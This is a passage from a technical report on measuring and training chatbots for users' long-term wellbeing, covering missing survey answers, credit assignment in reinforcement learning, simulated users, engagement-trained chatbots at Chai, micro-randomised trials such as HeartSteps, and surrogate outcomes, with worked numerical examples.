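Zhao et al. and Ibrahim et al. used a related method, full-information maximum likelihood, which fits a statistical model to whatever answers each person gave. It also assumes that recorded information explains why answers are missing. Zhao et al. got similar results when they used weights instead, but this doesn't test the assumption, because both methods depend on it.

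### Bounds on the effect

A developer can calculate the range of possible effects without guessing the missing scores. The most cautious way is to replace every missing score first with 0 and then with 100. Arm A's true average must then lie between 48 and 68, and arm B's between 45.6 and 73.6, so version B could be anything from 22.4 points worse to 25.6 points better. This range requires no assumption about who answers, but it is far too wide to detect an effect of one or two points.

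Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower. They assume that the version affects answering in one direction only, so that everyone who would answer under B would also answer under A. Arm A's respondents then include some extra people who would have stayed silent under B. Their share is (0.80 − 0.72) / 0.80, or 10%. The developer doesn't know who they are, so the method removes the lowest-scoring tenth of A's respondents and then, separately, the highest-scoring tenth:

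A without the lowest tenth: (0.8 × 67.5 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.9 = 63.3

A without the highest tenth: (0.7 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 30) / 0.9 = 59.2

Subtracting each figure from B's 63.3 gives an effect between 0 and 4.2 points. The true effect, zero, is at the lower end of this range because all the extra respondents were low scorers. The result applies only to people who would answer under either version, so it leaves out the users whom B drove away.

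Version C breaks the assumption about direction because it gained some happy respondents and lost some unhappy ones. A and C have equal response rates, so the method would still remove nobody and give a gain of exactly 3.75 points, with no range.

Even when the assumption holds, small differences in response rates between arms produce wide bounds. For bell-shaped scores, removing 1% of one arm's respondents gives a range about 0.05 SD wide, as large as the effect a developer hopes to find. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in response rates at the end of the intervention would require removing about 14% of the long abstainers. By a rough calculation, the estimated 0.10 SD benefit for loneliness could then range from a harm of 0.15 SD to a benefit of 0.35 SD, before allowing for chance. The extremes are unlikely, since they require all the extra respondents to be the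 loneliest or the least lonely people in the group, but the data alone can't exclude them.

### Paying a sample of the people who didn't answer

A developer can learn about the missing users by making a serious effort to reach a few of them. With 10,000 users in each arm, 2,000 people don't answer under A and 2,800 don't under B. The developer picks a tenth of them at random, pays them to respond, and counts each of their answers ten times. In arm B, the non-respondents average 51.4, which brings the overall average back to 60:

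0.72 × 63.3 + 0.28 × 51.4 = 60

At $25 each, these 480 extra answers would cost $12,000. The standard error of the difference between arms rises from about 0.4 points to 0.6, because a few answers now represent many people, but that increase is worth accepting to remove an error of 3.3 points.

The method works fully only if nearly everyone in the paid sample responds and payment doesn't change what people say. If the unhappiest users still refuse, some of the error remains. The developer can check for this by randomising the size of the payment. If larger payments bring in more people and the average score falls, the people who are hardest to reach are probably doing worse.

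### Scores inferred from conversations

A developer could also try to do without surveys. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a language model to predict people's PHQ-9 scores from their first week of conversations with Ash. For 422 users whom the model was not trained on, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.67, and the average error was four points. All the authors work for the company that makes Ash.

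Such predictions can cover far more people. Wolfe and colleagues predicted scores for 23,813 users, 80 times as many as had answered the questionnaire twice. Those who answered twice improved by 0.51 SD. In the predictions, the heaviest users improved by 0.54 SD and the early dropouts by 0.13 SD. There was no control group, so none of these figures measures the chatbot's effect, but they suggest that the people who answered were not typical.

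The predictions only partly solve the problem of missing answers. Tieleman and colleagues trained the model mainly on people who had completed the PHQ-9 and tested it only on such people, so it may be less accurate for everyone else. It also overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones. It placed only one of the 29 users with minimal depression in the right category and recognised 40% of the severe cases. A version that helped or harmed people at the extremes could therefore appear to have less effect than it did.

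Above all, the method needs recent conversations. A user who deletes the app in week two leaves no text from week eight, so the developer would still have to contact them to find out how they were.

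## Dividing one delayed score among many replies

Even if every user answered the week-eight survey, the developer would have one score per person and hundreds of replies to train on. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to divide the score that is right on average, but wellbeing questionnaires are so noisy that the average only becomes reliable over an enormous number of users.

### One score for every reply

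The simplest method, an algorithm called REINFORCE, changes the model in this direction:

∇J = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(reply | history)]

J is the policy's average score, and R is one user's final score. π(reply | history) is the probability that the policy produces a reply, given the conversation so far. ∇ is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the model's internal settings to raise a quantity fastest. The sum covers all the policy's replies to one user, and E is the average over users.

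For Ruth, R is 68, and it multiplies all 300 terms. The procedure therefore pushes up the probability of a reply about dinner with the same weight as a reply about her sister. Her data alone can't distinguish the effects of the two replies, so that information has to come from other users who received different replies and had different scores.

Averaged over enough users, training on the delayed score doesn't favor replies that have no effect on wellbeing. Suppose the model has two equally likely answers to a question about dinner, and neither affects wellbeing. The score pushes both probabilities in the same direction by the same amount on average, and because they must add up to one, neither answer becomes more likely. In theory, the same cancellation prevents training from rewarding or punishing replies just because the chatbot tends to give them to people having a bad week, but a reward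 model fitted to old logs doesn't have this protection.

Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the reply. This leaves the average direction unchanged. Ruth's expected score, given her starting score, was 62.3, so each reply to her would receive 5.7 instead of 68. But differences from the expected score still have an SD of about 16 points. If 300 replies together raise the WHO-5 by 0.05 SD, each contributes about 0.004 points on average.

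*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, describes a popular variant called GRPO, which uses the average result of several attempts at the same prompt as the baseline. Everything the model wrote in one attempt still receives the same credit.

A value function forecasts the final score from the history so far. The credit for reply 140 is the change in the forecast between that reply and the next one. If the forecast rises from 63 to 64, the reply gets one point, whatever happens to Ruth in the following weeks. But the change also reflects anything Ruth mentions in her next message, so a reply can get credit because she has just found a job.

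Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step between the reply and the reward. This reduces noise when rewards arrive throughout a task, but with a single reward at the end, it mostly favours recent replies. At γ = 0.95, half the credit would go to Ruth's last 14 replies, which cover less than three days, and her first reply would receive about 0.00002% of the score. If the most useful reply came in week two, it would receive almost no credit.

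### The cost of credit for a single reply

The model could show some behaviours in any reply, such as asking a question before giving advice. If using one such behaviour in all T replies, rather than in none, raises the final score by d, and each reply contributes equally, then each contributes d/T.

The cheapest experiment gives half the users a version that always asks and the other half a version that never does. The earlier sample-size formula, without a baseline survey and with both arms counted together, becomes:

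N = 4 × 7.85 / d²

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 2.80².

Now suppose that the system tosses a coin before each reply to decide whether to ask. This is closer to reinforcement learning, where the system draws every reply at random. The number of replies with a question, K, averages T/2 and has an SD of √T/2. With 300 replies, about two-thirds of users get between 141 and 159 questions. The developer pools all the replies by fitting a straight line to final scores against K. The true slope is d/T and its standard error is 2/√(NT), so:

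d/T = 2.80 × 2/√(NT), which gives N = T × 4 × 7.85 / d²

The extra factor of T appears because the coin tosses give almost everyone nearly the same mix. Most comparisons are then between people whose totals differ by 10 or 20 questions, whereas randomising whole users allows a comparison between people who got 300 questions and people who got none.

Crediting reply 140 alone is even harder. The developer has to compare users who got a question at that point with users who didn't, and the two groups differ by only d/T. Replacing d with d/T in the first formula multiplies the required sample size by T².

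| Experiment | Users needed | With d = 0.05 and T = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomise whole users | 4 × 7.85 / d² | 12,600 |
| Randomise each reply and pool the effects | T times as many | 3.8 million |
| Randomise each reply and credit one of them | T² times as many | 1.1 billion |

A baseline survey whose scores correlate at 0.7 with the later scores would roughly halve all three figures. Even so, if only one in 600 invited people completed the study, as in Meta's Facebook experiment, the pooled estimate would require more than a billion invitations.

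Training doesn't require every change to be statistically significant, because small steps in roughly the right direction can add up. But with 12,600 users, the pooled estimate would have the right sign only 56% of the time, and the estimate for one reply 50.4% of the time, so most of what the model learned would be noise.

An ideal value function would remove one factor of T from both reply-level figures. If the forecast included all the news about Ruth's life as it arrived, and each reply's effect appeared immediately, the credit for reply 140 would contain only about 1/T of the total variance. The pooled estimate would then need only 12,600 users. In practice, Ruth mentions only some of what happens to her, and the developer has to learn the forecast from the same scarce, noisy scores.

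### Unequal effects and interactions

The replies are unlikely to have equal effects. Suppose only ten of the 300 matter, perhaps those about the quarrel, and the developer knows which ten. Pooling those ten requires 126,000 users, and crediting one of them requires 1.3 million. If the developer doesn't know which replies matter, it has to pool all 300, which still requires 3.8 million users.

In the most favourable case, one reply produces the whole effect. Testing for that effect would take 12,600 users, or about 34,000 if the developer had to search all 300 positions and tighten the significance threshold accordingly. These figures apply only if replies at the same position are comparable across users, but Ruth's reply 140 might be about her sister and another user's about a spreadsheet. The developer would have to group replies by situation instead, and each situation would come up for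 only some users.

Zhang similarly estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. But according to the survey, no multiplier based on length alone applies everywhere, because the noise depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related.

Experiments that randomize each reply can miss an effect completely when replies interact. Suppose users benefit only if the assistant is consistent in every reply. Coin tosses would almost never produce 300 consistent replies, so the developer would find no effect, while an experiment that randomized whole users would find the full effect. The same happens if one well-timed question is enough to help, because nearly everyone in the coin-toss experiment would get at least one.

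The Shapley value is the best-known convention for dividing credit between actions that interact. It averages each action's contribution over all the orders in which the actions could be added. In the earlier example, where a visit worth four points depended on two replies, each reply would get two points. An exact calculation for n replies requires the result for each of the 2^n possible subsets of replies.

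### No second attempt

A chess program can replay whole games, or it can return to move 40 and try a different move. In a survey, Zhang describes VinePPO, a method for mathematics that stops partway through a solution, generates several continuations and compares how often they reach the right answer. Zhang also proves that restoring the same state, trying two actions and continuing by the same rules gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the actions' expected results.

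A developer can write sixteen versions of reply 140 but can send Ruth only one, and they can't return her to week four to try another. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) points out that credit assignment often has to rely on a single run, even though that run could have gone differently by chance.

It may be impossible to tell from existing conversation logs whether a reply helped or harmed. Zhang gives an example where a hidden fact determines the action and every recorded outcome is good. The logs are consistent with the action helping on average and with it harming on average, because the two cases differ only in what would have happened under a different action. A chatbot developer can avoid this problem by recording everything that influenced each reply, including stored memories and hidden instructions, and the probability with which the reply was drawn. The random draws then serve as a small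 experiment, but they don't reduce the number of users required.

A single score at the end of a task can fail even when systems can repeat the task and check the results. Zhang describes experiments with an agent-training system called RAGEN in which agents that received feedback only at the end settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

### Redistributing the score

Reward redistribution tries to turn the final score into smaller rewards along the way. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced the best-known method and tested it on simulated tasks. The method trains a network to predict the final result from the steps so far, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction, much as one would with a value function.

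*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises cruder alternatives. IRCR gives every step an equal share. Randomised return decomposition (RRD) learns a reward for each step by fitting random subsets of steps to the final result.

Redistribution helps most when the recorded steps explain the result, as the moves in a chess game do. Ruth's conversations explain little of her final score, so the network may assign credit to topics that merely correlate with better lives, such as holiday bookings.

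Hindsight credit assignment reverses the question. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), the aim is to estimate how relevant an action was, given the result that followed. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the version based on final scores, in which the credit for an action is proportional to:

1 − π(action | history) / h(action | history, final score)

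Here h is the probability that the model took the action, given the user's later score. Suppose the model suggests phoning a relative in 20% of conversations about family quarrels, but in 25% of those whose users later reach a certain high score. The credit factor for that suggestion is 1 − 0.20/0.25, or 0.2. If both figures were 20%, the factor would be zero, and the suggestion would get no credit even when the user did very well. For the same reason, replies about dinner would no longer get credit for Ruth's new job.

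h is hard to estimate. If the model shows a behaviour half the time, and that behaviour contributes 1/300 of a 0.05 SD effect, it would appear 50.004% of the time among users who score one SD above average. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about as many users as measuring the behaviour's effect directly. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and the original paper tested the idea only on small illustrative tasks.

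Newer methods use a language model to judge in hindsight which steps mattered. Zhang cautions that the judgement depends on the model making it, and that knowing the result doesn't separate luck from contribution. A model given Ruth's history and her final score of 68 could easily produce a convincing explanation of which reply caused it.

### Splitting a session rating among turns

The closest tests with ratings from real people used single conversations. *Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The researchers trained a reward model to score each turn so that the scores added up to this rating, then used the reward model to train Llama 2. Crowd workers judged the replies Llama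 2 produced after training.

Splitting the rating didn't work by itself. With RRD, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all eight criteria, including the share of judges who would want to talk to it again (11% against 28%). The turn scores often differed little from the average. RUDDER's predictions of the overall rating had a larger squared error than guessing the mean every time (286 against 245).

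Lee and colleagues got better results when they added immediate feedback on each reply, which the final rating lacked. A classifier checked whether the listener's face showed positive emotion, and the reward model learned from both this and the final rating. The share of judges who would talk to the chatbot again rose to 42%. The researchers ran each training procedure only once, so some of the differences may be luck.

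*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used the same recordings but split each rating with a language model, o3-mini. Given the transcript and the final rating, o3-mini assigned each of one speaker's turns a share so that the shares added up to the rating. A reward model trained on these shares matched the overall ratings far better than RRD, with a squared error of 25 instead of 172.

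A split can add up to the correct total and still be wrong, as it would if the opening greeting got the whole rating. The text-only splits gave turns that made the listener look pleased no more credit than other turns. Splits that also used descriptions of the listener's face and voice gave the pleasing turns slightly more. Judges still preferred the trained chatbots to the original on several criteria, so the splits contained some useful information, perhaps from o3-mini's general ability to recognize a good reply. The paper also acknowledges that small changes to the prompt can alter the splits considerably.

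### Simulated users

Simulations restore the second attempt that real users can't provide. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models for emotional support with a language model playing the user and another scoring each reply. The system represents the user's unmet needs as three numbers, for being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act. Its distance from a fully supported state is:

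distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

Each reply earns the amount by which it shortens this distance. If the needs go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reply earns two points. The reply also earns credit for later progress, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn. MICA compares this longer-term credit with that of replies at the same turn number in other attempts at the scenario. It can't compare replies to a user in an identical state, because emotional conversations diverge from the first reply.

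The researchers used 727 scenarios with at most 15 or 30 turns. Their largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 68.9 to 84.2 on a test of simulated support conversations. It reached only 73.6 when trained with GRPO, using the same turn-by-turn rewards added into one score per conversation. This is good evidence that per-reply credit helps when each reply can be measured. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that relying on such measurements is a key limitation, and a survey eight weeks later doesn't provide a measurement for each reply. Replacing the scoring model changed the results little, but all the scorers were language models and may make the same mistakes. *RLVER* (2026) also trains on emotion scores from simulated users during the conversation.

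*Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes a system that generates several possible replies to an unfinished conversation and simulates how the conversation would continue after each. A critic model scores whether the user's problem has been resolved. The reward is the average of that score and the reciprocal of the number of turns, so a critic score of 1 gives a reward of 0.75 after two turns and 0.56 after eight. A reward model learns to predict which replies lead to good continuations, and GRPO then uses those predictions to train the chatbot.

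In tests with GPT-4o as both user and critic, the success rate of a model based on Qwen2.5 rose from 26.5% to 41.5%. The gain depended heavily on the reward model, and one trained to rank replies brought almost no improvement. Three annotators with a background in psychology also preferred the trained model's replies. But the "future" was the rest of one conversation, about seven turns on average, and Yang and colleagues say they didn't measure changes in real users' emotions.

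A developer could extend the simulation to eight weeks, but the simulator would then have to predict how Ruth's sister reacts to the phone call and whether Ruth gets the job. Training would teach the chatbot to do well under the simulator's assumptions about people's lives, and the developer could find out whether those assumptions were accurate only from the outcomes of real users.

### Retention at Chai

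None of these experiments trained on a real person's outcome measured weeks after the replies. The longest gap between a reply and the human rating used to train on it was about half an hour, in the video conversations. An older commercial experiment measured a real outcome after a month, but it wasn't wellbeing.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted more people to keep using Chai, an app for talking to invented characters. They trained small reward models on signals from individual replies, such as whether the user kept talking or asked for a different reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

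To label replies by whether the conversation continued, the researchers had to decide which ones had driven a user away. They blamed the last few before the user left and counted all earlier replies as good. Blaming the last two worked better than blaming only the last one, and going further back brought no improvement. Because this rule assigns credit only by recency, it cannot detect a reply whose off-putting effect appeared a week later.

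Separate groups of new users then tried each reward model for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot without one.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked the worst of the three signals for its commercial goal. Measuring retention also avoids missing answers, because a user who leaves is recorded as not retained.

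Even with these advantages, Irvine and colleagues used 30-day retention only to compare groups. Training the chatbot directly on retention would have meant dividing a single yes-or-no outcome among all the replies it had sent a user that month.

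## Randomising single messages and measuring later outcomes

Researchers who develop health apps have a smaller version of the chatbot developer's problem. An app for sedentary people might send hundreds of short notifications over several weeks, and its designers want to know which ones helped and in what circumstances. A common solution is to randomise each notification separately. This works well for effects that appear within an hour, but it gives much less precise estimates of one notification's effect on an outcome weeks later.

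### Just-in-time interventions

A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a set of rules for offering support at moments when a person can use it. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes its main parts. Decision points are the moments when an app could act. Tailoring variables are facts about the person or situation, such as location or stress. A decision rule uses these variables to determine what the app does at each decision point, for example sending a breathing exercise whenever stress is high.

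Each message is meant to change a proximal outcome, which researchers measure soon afterwards. They hope this change will later improve a distal outcome, the intervention's ultimate goal. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of MARS, a study of people trying to quit smoking. Every two waking hours, the app could suggest an easy self-control strategy, suggest a more demanding one or send nothing. The proximal outcome was whether the person had used such a strategy in the past hour, and the distal outcome was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12.

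When a message would be unsafe or pointless, for instance while someone is driving, researchers count the person as unavailable and the app sends nothing. The data therefore can't show what a message would have done at those moments.

A chatbot can follow the same kind of rule. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a coaching chatbot asks users to rate their stress from 0 to 5 at the end of some sessions. If the answer is above 2, the chatbot offers one of 23 short exercises, and the user then rates from 1 to 10 how well it worked. A bandit algorithm chooses the exercise, gradually favouring those with the best ratings. Like a thumbs-up, this rating comes too early to reflect any lasting effect.

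### The HeartSteps trial

A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant many times. HeartSteps used this design to test activity suggestions on 37 sedentary adults over six weeks. Participants chose five times of day in advance, and at each one the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. Half of the suggestions were for a walk of two to five minutes, and the rest were for a minute or two of movement to break up sitting.

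*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that each person had 210 decision points, for a total of 7,770. People were available at about 80% of them. The app sent nothing if someone was driving or already walking, or had switched the suggestions off.

The researchers had planned two suggestions a day. During pilot testing, people missed about one a day because their phones were in bags or coat pockets, so the team raised the average to three. For the proximal outcome, they counted steps over the next 30 minutes, because 15 minutes might have been too short for people to act on a suggestion and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking.

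On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half-hour by 14% (95% interval −1% to 31%). Qian and colleagues estimate the effect at 66% on the first day and 16% halfway through the study. The straight line they fitted reaches zero around day 29. People may have got used to the notifications, or tired of them.

A trial with only 37 people can measure such effects because every decision point has its own outcome. If the researchers had randomised each person once and measured them once, the standard error of the difference would have been 2/√37, or 0.33 SD, and they could have reliably detected only effects above about 0.9 SD. HeartSteps had about 6,200 decision points at which people were available. With a probability of 0.6, the standard error becomes:

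1 / √(6,200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.026 SD

The trial could therefore detect an effect of about 0.07 SD if suggestions work about equally well for everyone and the effect of each ends before the next decision. Permanent differences between people hardly matter, because an active person contributes high step counts both with and without suggestions.

A wellbeing questionnaire at week eight doesn't offer this advantage, because it gives each person one score however many times the system randomised them.

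### The effect of one message on the final outcome

Researchers usually report the result of a micro-randomised trial as a causal excursion effect. An excursion is a single departure from the trial's rule for sending messages. The app follows the rule up to decision point t, and the effect is the average difference in the proximal outcome between sending a message at t and not sending one:

E[next outcome if the app sends a message at t − next outcome if it doesn't]

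The average covers only people who are available at t, and it includes whatever mix of earlier messages the rule has produced.

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends this idea to an outcome at the end of the trial. Here the app follows the rule at every other decision point, both before and after t:

τ(t) = E[Y(message at t) − Y(no message at t)]

Y is the final outcome. Anyone who is unavailable at t gets no message in either case, so their difference is zero. The researcher can estimate τ(t) by weighting the final outcomes that people actually had:

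τ(t) = E[I × (A × Y/p − (1 − A) × Y/(1 − p))]

I is 1 if the person was available at t and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the app sent a message and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability of sending one, given everything recorded up to that point. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but here the researcher set p and so doesn't have to estimate it.

Suppose a chatbot has two conversations with each user about a personal problem. In each one, it suggests with probability 0.5 that the user contact a friend. Eight weeks later, the WHO-5 scores are:

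| Suggestions | Share of users | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 25% | 60 |
| First only | 25% | 64 |
| Second only | 25% | 62 |
| Both | 25% | 63 |

Everyone is available and p is always 0.5, so the formula doubles each user's score. The effect of the first suggestion is:

(2 × 0.25 × 64 + 2 × 0.25 × 63) − (2 × 0.25 × 60 + 2 × 0.25 × 62) = 63.5 − 61 = 2.5

The same calculation gives 0.5 for the second suggestion. This is the average of two opposite effects: the second suggestion adds two points for users who didn't get the first and subtracts one point for users who did, perhaps because it feels like nagging. Qian's method can estimate the effect separately for each group, which would lead the developer to a better rule of making the suggestion only once, for an average of 64.

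The distal effect also includes any change in availability. Suppose instead that each suggestion adds two points, but the first makes users 30 percentage points less likely to return for another conversation. The effect of the first suggestion is then 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.7 points, because some users miss a second suggestion that would have helped them. A proximal outcome measured the next day would not reflect this loss.

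### What HeartSteps found about later activity

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, with average daily steps in week six as the distal outcome and the 175 decision points of the first five weeks as the possible excursions. The results were:

| Effect on daily steps in week six | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One suggestion, averaged over weeks one to five | 69 | −107 to 245 |
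| A suggestion at the first decision point | 344 | −74 to 761 |
| Change with each later decision point | −3.4 | −7.5 to 0.7 |

Based on the estimates, early suggestions seem to have had larger long-term effects than late ones, even though the late ones were closer to the final measurement. Qian proposes that early suggestions may help people form a habit, while late ones reach people who already have the habit or have stopped paying attention. If chatbot use follows a similar pattern, discounting would reward the wrong replies, because it gives most of the credit to recent ones.

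But all three intervals include zero, and the estimates are implausibly large. If the effects of all 175 decisions added up, an average of 69 steps each would mean about 12,000 extra steps a day. Excursion effects don't have to add up, but a series of phone notifications is unlikely to achieve anything close to that. An average of 5 steps, or about 900 a day in total, is more believable. Judging by the width of the interval, detecting that would take roughly 94,000 participants instead of 37.

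The timing is also uncertain. The straight line reaches zero after about 100 decision points, near the end of week three. A more flexible curve peaks at the end of week one and reaches zero about a week later. Participants were still receiving random suggestions in week six, so the results might have differed if the suggestions had stopped.

An immediate increase in walking may not last, since someone who takes a walk after a suggestion might walk less that evening. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) therefore estimates how much of the long-term effect came about through steps in the first half-hour. In week six, the effect through those steps was 25 steps a day (−3 to 53), and the effect through all other routes together was 32 (−110 to 174). For the first suggestion, the effect through immediate walking was 73 steps (26 to 120). This is some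 evidence that the proximal outcome matters for later activity, but the half-hour count could miss a much larger effect in either direction.

### Trials with language models

Researchers have begun to use the same design with language models. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that psychotherapy students use to practise speaking to simulated patients. For five weeks, 25 students started sessions whenever they liked. After each session, the system chose one of four review activities with equal probability. Students reflected on either particular things they had said or the whole session, with or without AI feedback.

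The system randomised each student a median of seven times. On a seven-point scale for learning, students rated AI feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks 1.29 points higher (0.29 to 2.29) than general reflection without feedback, though the ratings covered only 91 of the 171 sessions. But the same activity reduced students' use of strong questions in their next practice session, as scored by an automatic classifier. Louie and colleagues suggest students may have been trying other techniques. The drop could also be chance, since the researchers tested four skills.

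*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly assigned each participant every day to one of five methods for choosing or writing a motivational message, and some of these methods used a language model. This is closer to randomising what a chatbot says, but participants received only one message a day. The coaching chatbot mentioned earlier had versions that differed in empathy, but each person used the same version throughout. None of these studies randomised individual replies within an open-ended conversation.

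Tailoring messages to each person may not change later outcomes by a detectable amount. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,121 adults to three groups for 60 days. One group received therapy-based texts chosen by a learning algorithm, one received texts chosen at random, and one received messages that only asked about mood. Depression scores fell by 25% across the trial, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

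### A trial of suggesting contact with a friend

A chatbot developer could use the design to test one conversational behaviour, such as suggesting that a user contact a friend about a problem. The trial would last eight weeks and include only adults who had agreed to take part.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Decision point | The first message in a conversation that describes a personal problem |
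| Eligibility | The user has mentioned a friend or relative, is not in crisis, has not described that person as abusive, and has had no decision point in the past three days |
| Randomised choice | With probability 0.5, a hidden instruction to suggest contacting that person; otherwise, an instruction to reply without such a suggestion |
| Proximal outcome | Whether the user talked to a friend or relative by the end of the next day |
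| Distal outcomes | WHO-5 and loneliness scores at week eight, adjusted for scores at the start |

The system has to decide eligibility before it randomises, using only what the user has already written. It also has to record the probability, the instruction and the full reply. The next-day question should go to everyone who was randomised, including people who haven't reopened the app. It should appear among questions about other activities, so that users who received the suggestion don't feel they are reporting on whether they obeyed it.

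Mood the next day is another possible proximal outcome. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed therapy-based text messages intended to improve mood. Contact with a friend is a better choice here because this suggestion is supposed to work through that contact, which is also easier to recall accurately.

Suppose 2,000 users have eight eligible conversations each and answer 60% of the next-day questions. The developer then has 9,600 answers. If 40% of users would have talked to someone anyway, detecting a rise to 43% requires about 8,500 answers, so the developer has enough.

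The wellbeing scores are much less informative. Suppose that making the suggestion in all eight conversations, rather than in none, would raise the WHO-5 score by 0.05 SD. Detecting this effect by randomising the suggestion separately in each conversation would take about 51,000 users who answer both surveys. If the developer instead randomly assigned each user to always or never receive the suggestion, 6,400 would be enough.

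It therefore makes sense to randomise some users once and others at each conversation. Qian and colleagues describe a precedent in BariFit, a 120-day trial of support for people who had had weight-loss surgery. The researchers randomised some features once, at the start, and others every day. A chatbot developer could measure wellbeing by assigning 6,400 users to "always" or "never" groups, and learn when people act on the suggestion by randomising each conversation for another 2,000 users.

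### Difficulties with conversations

A notification is a fixed text, but a language model will phrase the suggestion differently each time and probably change the rest of the reply too. It might ask fewer questions or sound less sympathetic. The trial measures the effect of the instruction, including these side effects. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) provides methods for comparing several kinds of message and cites a trial with seven options. A developer could use these methods to compare a few styles of suggestion, but each additional option leaves less data for the others.

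The model may also not always follow its instructions. If it suggests contacting someone in 90% of the replies that should include the suggestion and 20% of those that shouldn't, the measured effect is about 70% of the true one, and the required sample doubles. Comparing replies by what they actually contain would not solve this, because the model may leave out the suggestion when a friend seems unlikely to help.

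Carry-over between conversations makes the outcome window hard to choose. Ruth might wait until Sunday to phone her sister, so a next-day question would miss the call, while a week-long window could include further decision points. Lin and Qian's method handles longer windows by estimating the effect of one message followed by none for the rest of the window. With three more decision points, each with a 0.5 probability of a message, only one user in eight would have a usable history. An assistant with a memory might also ask about the phone call in a later conversation where the system had chosen no suggestion. The developer has to decide in advance whether that follow-up counts as part of the original suggestion.

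Users may also tire of hearing the same suggestion. Some will stop telling the chatbot about their problems and so have no more eligible conversations. The remaining decision points come mostly from people who don't mind the suggestion, so its proximal effect could seem stable even as it drives others away. The distal effect would include the users who stopped, but only if they answered the final survey.

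Fatigue is one reason why an excursion effect depends on the rest of the policy. Lin and Qian point out that the effect indicates whether to send a message more or less often than the trial did, not whether always sending it is better than never sending it. In the two-conversation example, the suggestions were worth 2.5 and 0.5 points when the chatbot made each with probability 0.5. If the developer responds by raising both probabilities to 0.9, most users who hear one suggestion will hear both, and the effects will fall to 1.3 and −0.7 points. The developer would need another eight-week trial to find out that the original estimates no longer applied.

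## Predicting long-term wellbeing from early measurements

A developer who changes a chatbot after each trial has to wait weeks or months to find out whether the latest change helped. The wait would be much shorter if measurements from the first two weeks could predict the effect on wellbeing six months later. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure whether a drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

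A surrogate can predict the outcome even if improving the surrogate doesn't improve the outcome. Users who talk to friends in week two may be happier in month six because they have good friends, and a chatbot that pushes people to phone acquaintances won't give them good friends. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the same difficulty in cancer research. A surrogate may predict which patients live longer, but a drug that improves the surrogate may be toxic enough to cancel the benefit.

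In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, quotes the definition: testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate should be equivalent to testing whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, researchers usually require that once they know a person's surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the outcome:

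W ⊥ Y | S

The condition Y ⊥ W | S means that the later outcome Y is independent of the treatment W among people with the same value of the surrogate S. Under this condition, if a user of version A and a user of version B have the same score in week two, the developer should expect the same score from both in month six.

### The surrogate index

No single measurement is likely to capture everything a chatbot does to someone's life. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome, using two datasets. The first contains people's early measurements and later outcomes, but not necessarily their treatment. The second comes from an experiment that has so far collected only the early measurements.

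Suppose a company surveyed some users last year in week two and again in month six. It fits an equation to their answers:

predicted WHO-5 in month six = 30 + 0.5 × WHO-5 in week two + 1 × days with friends in week two

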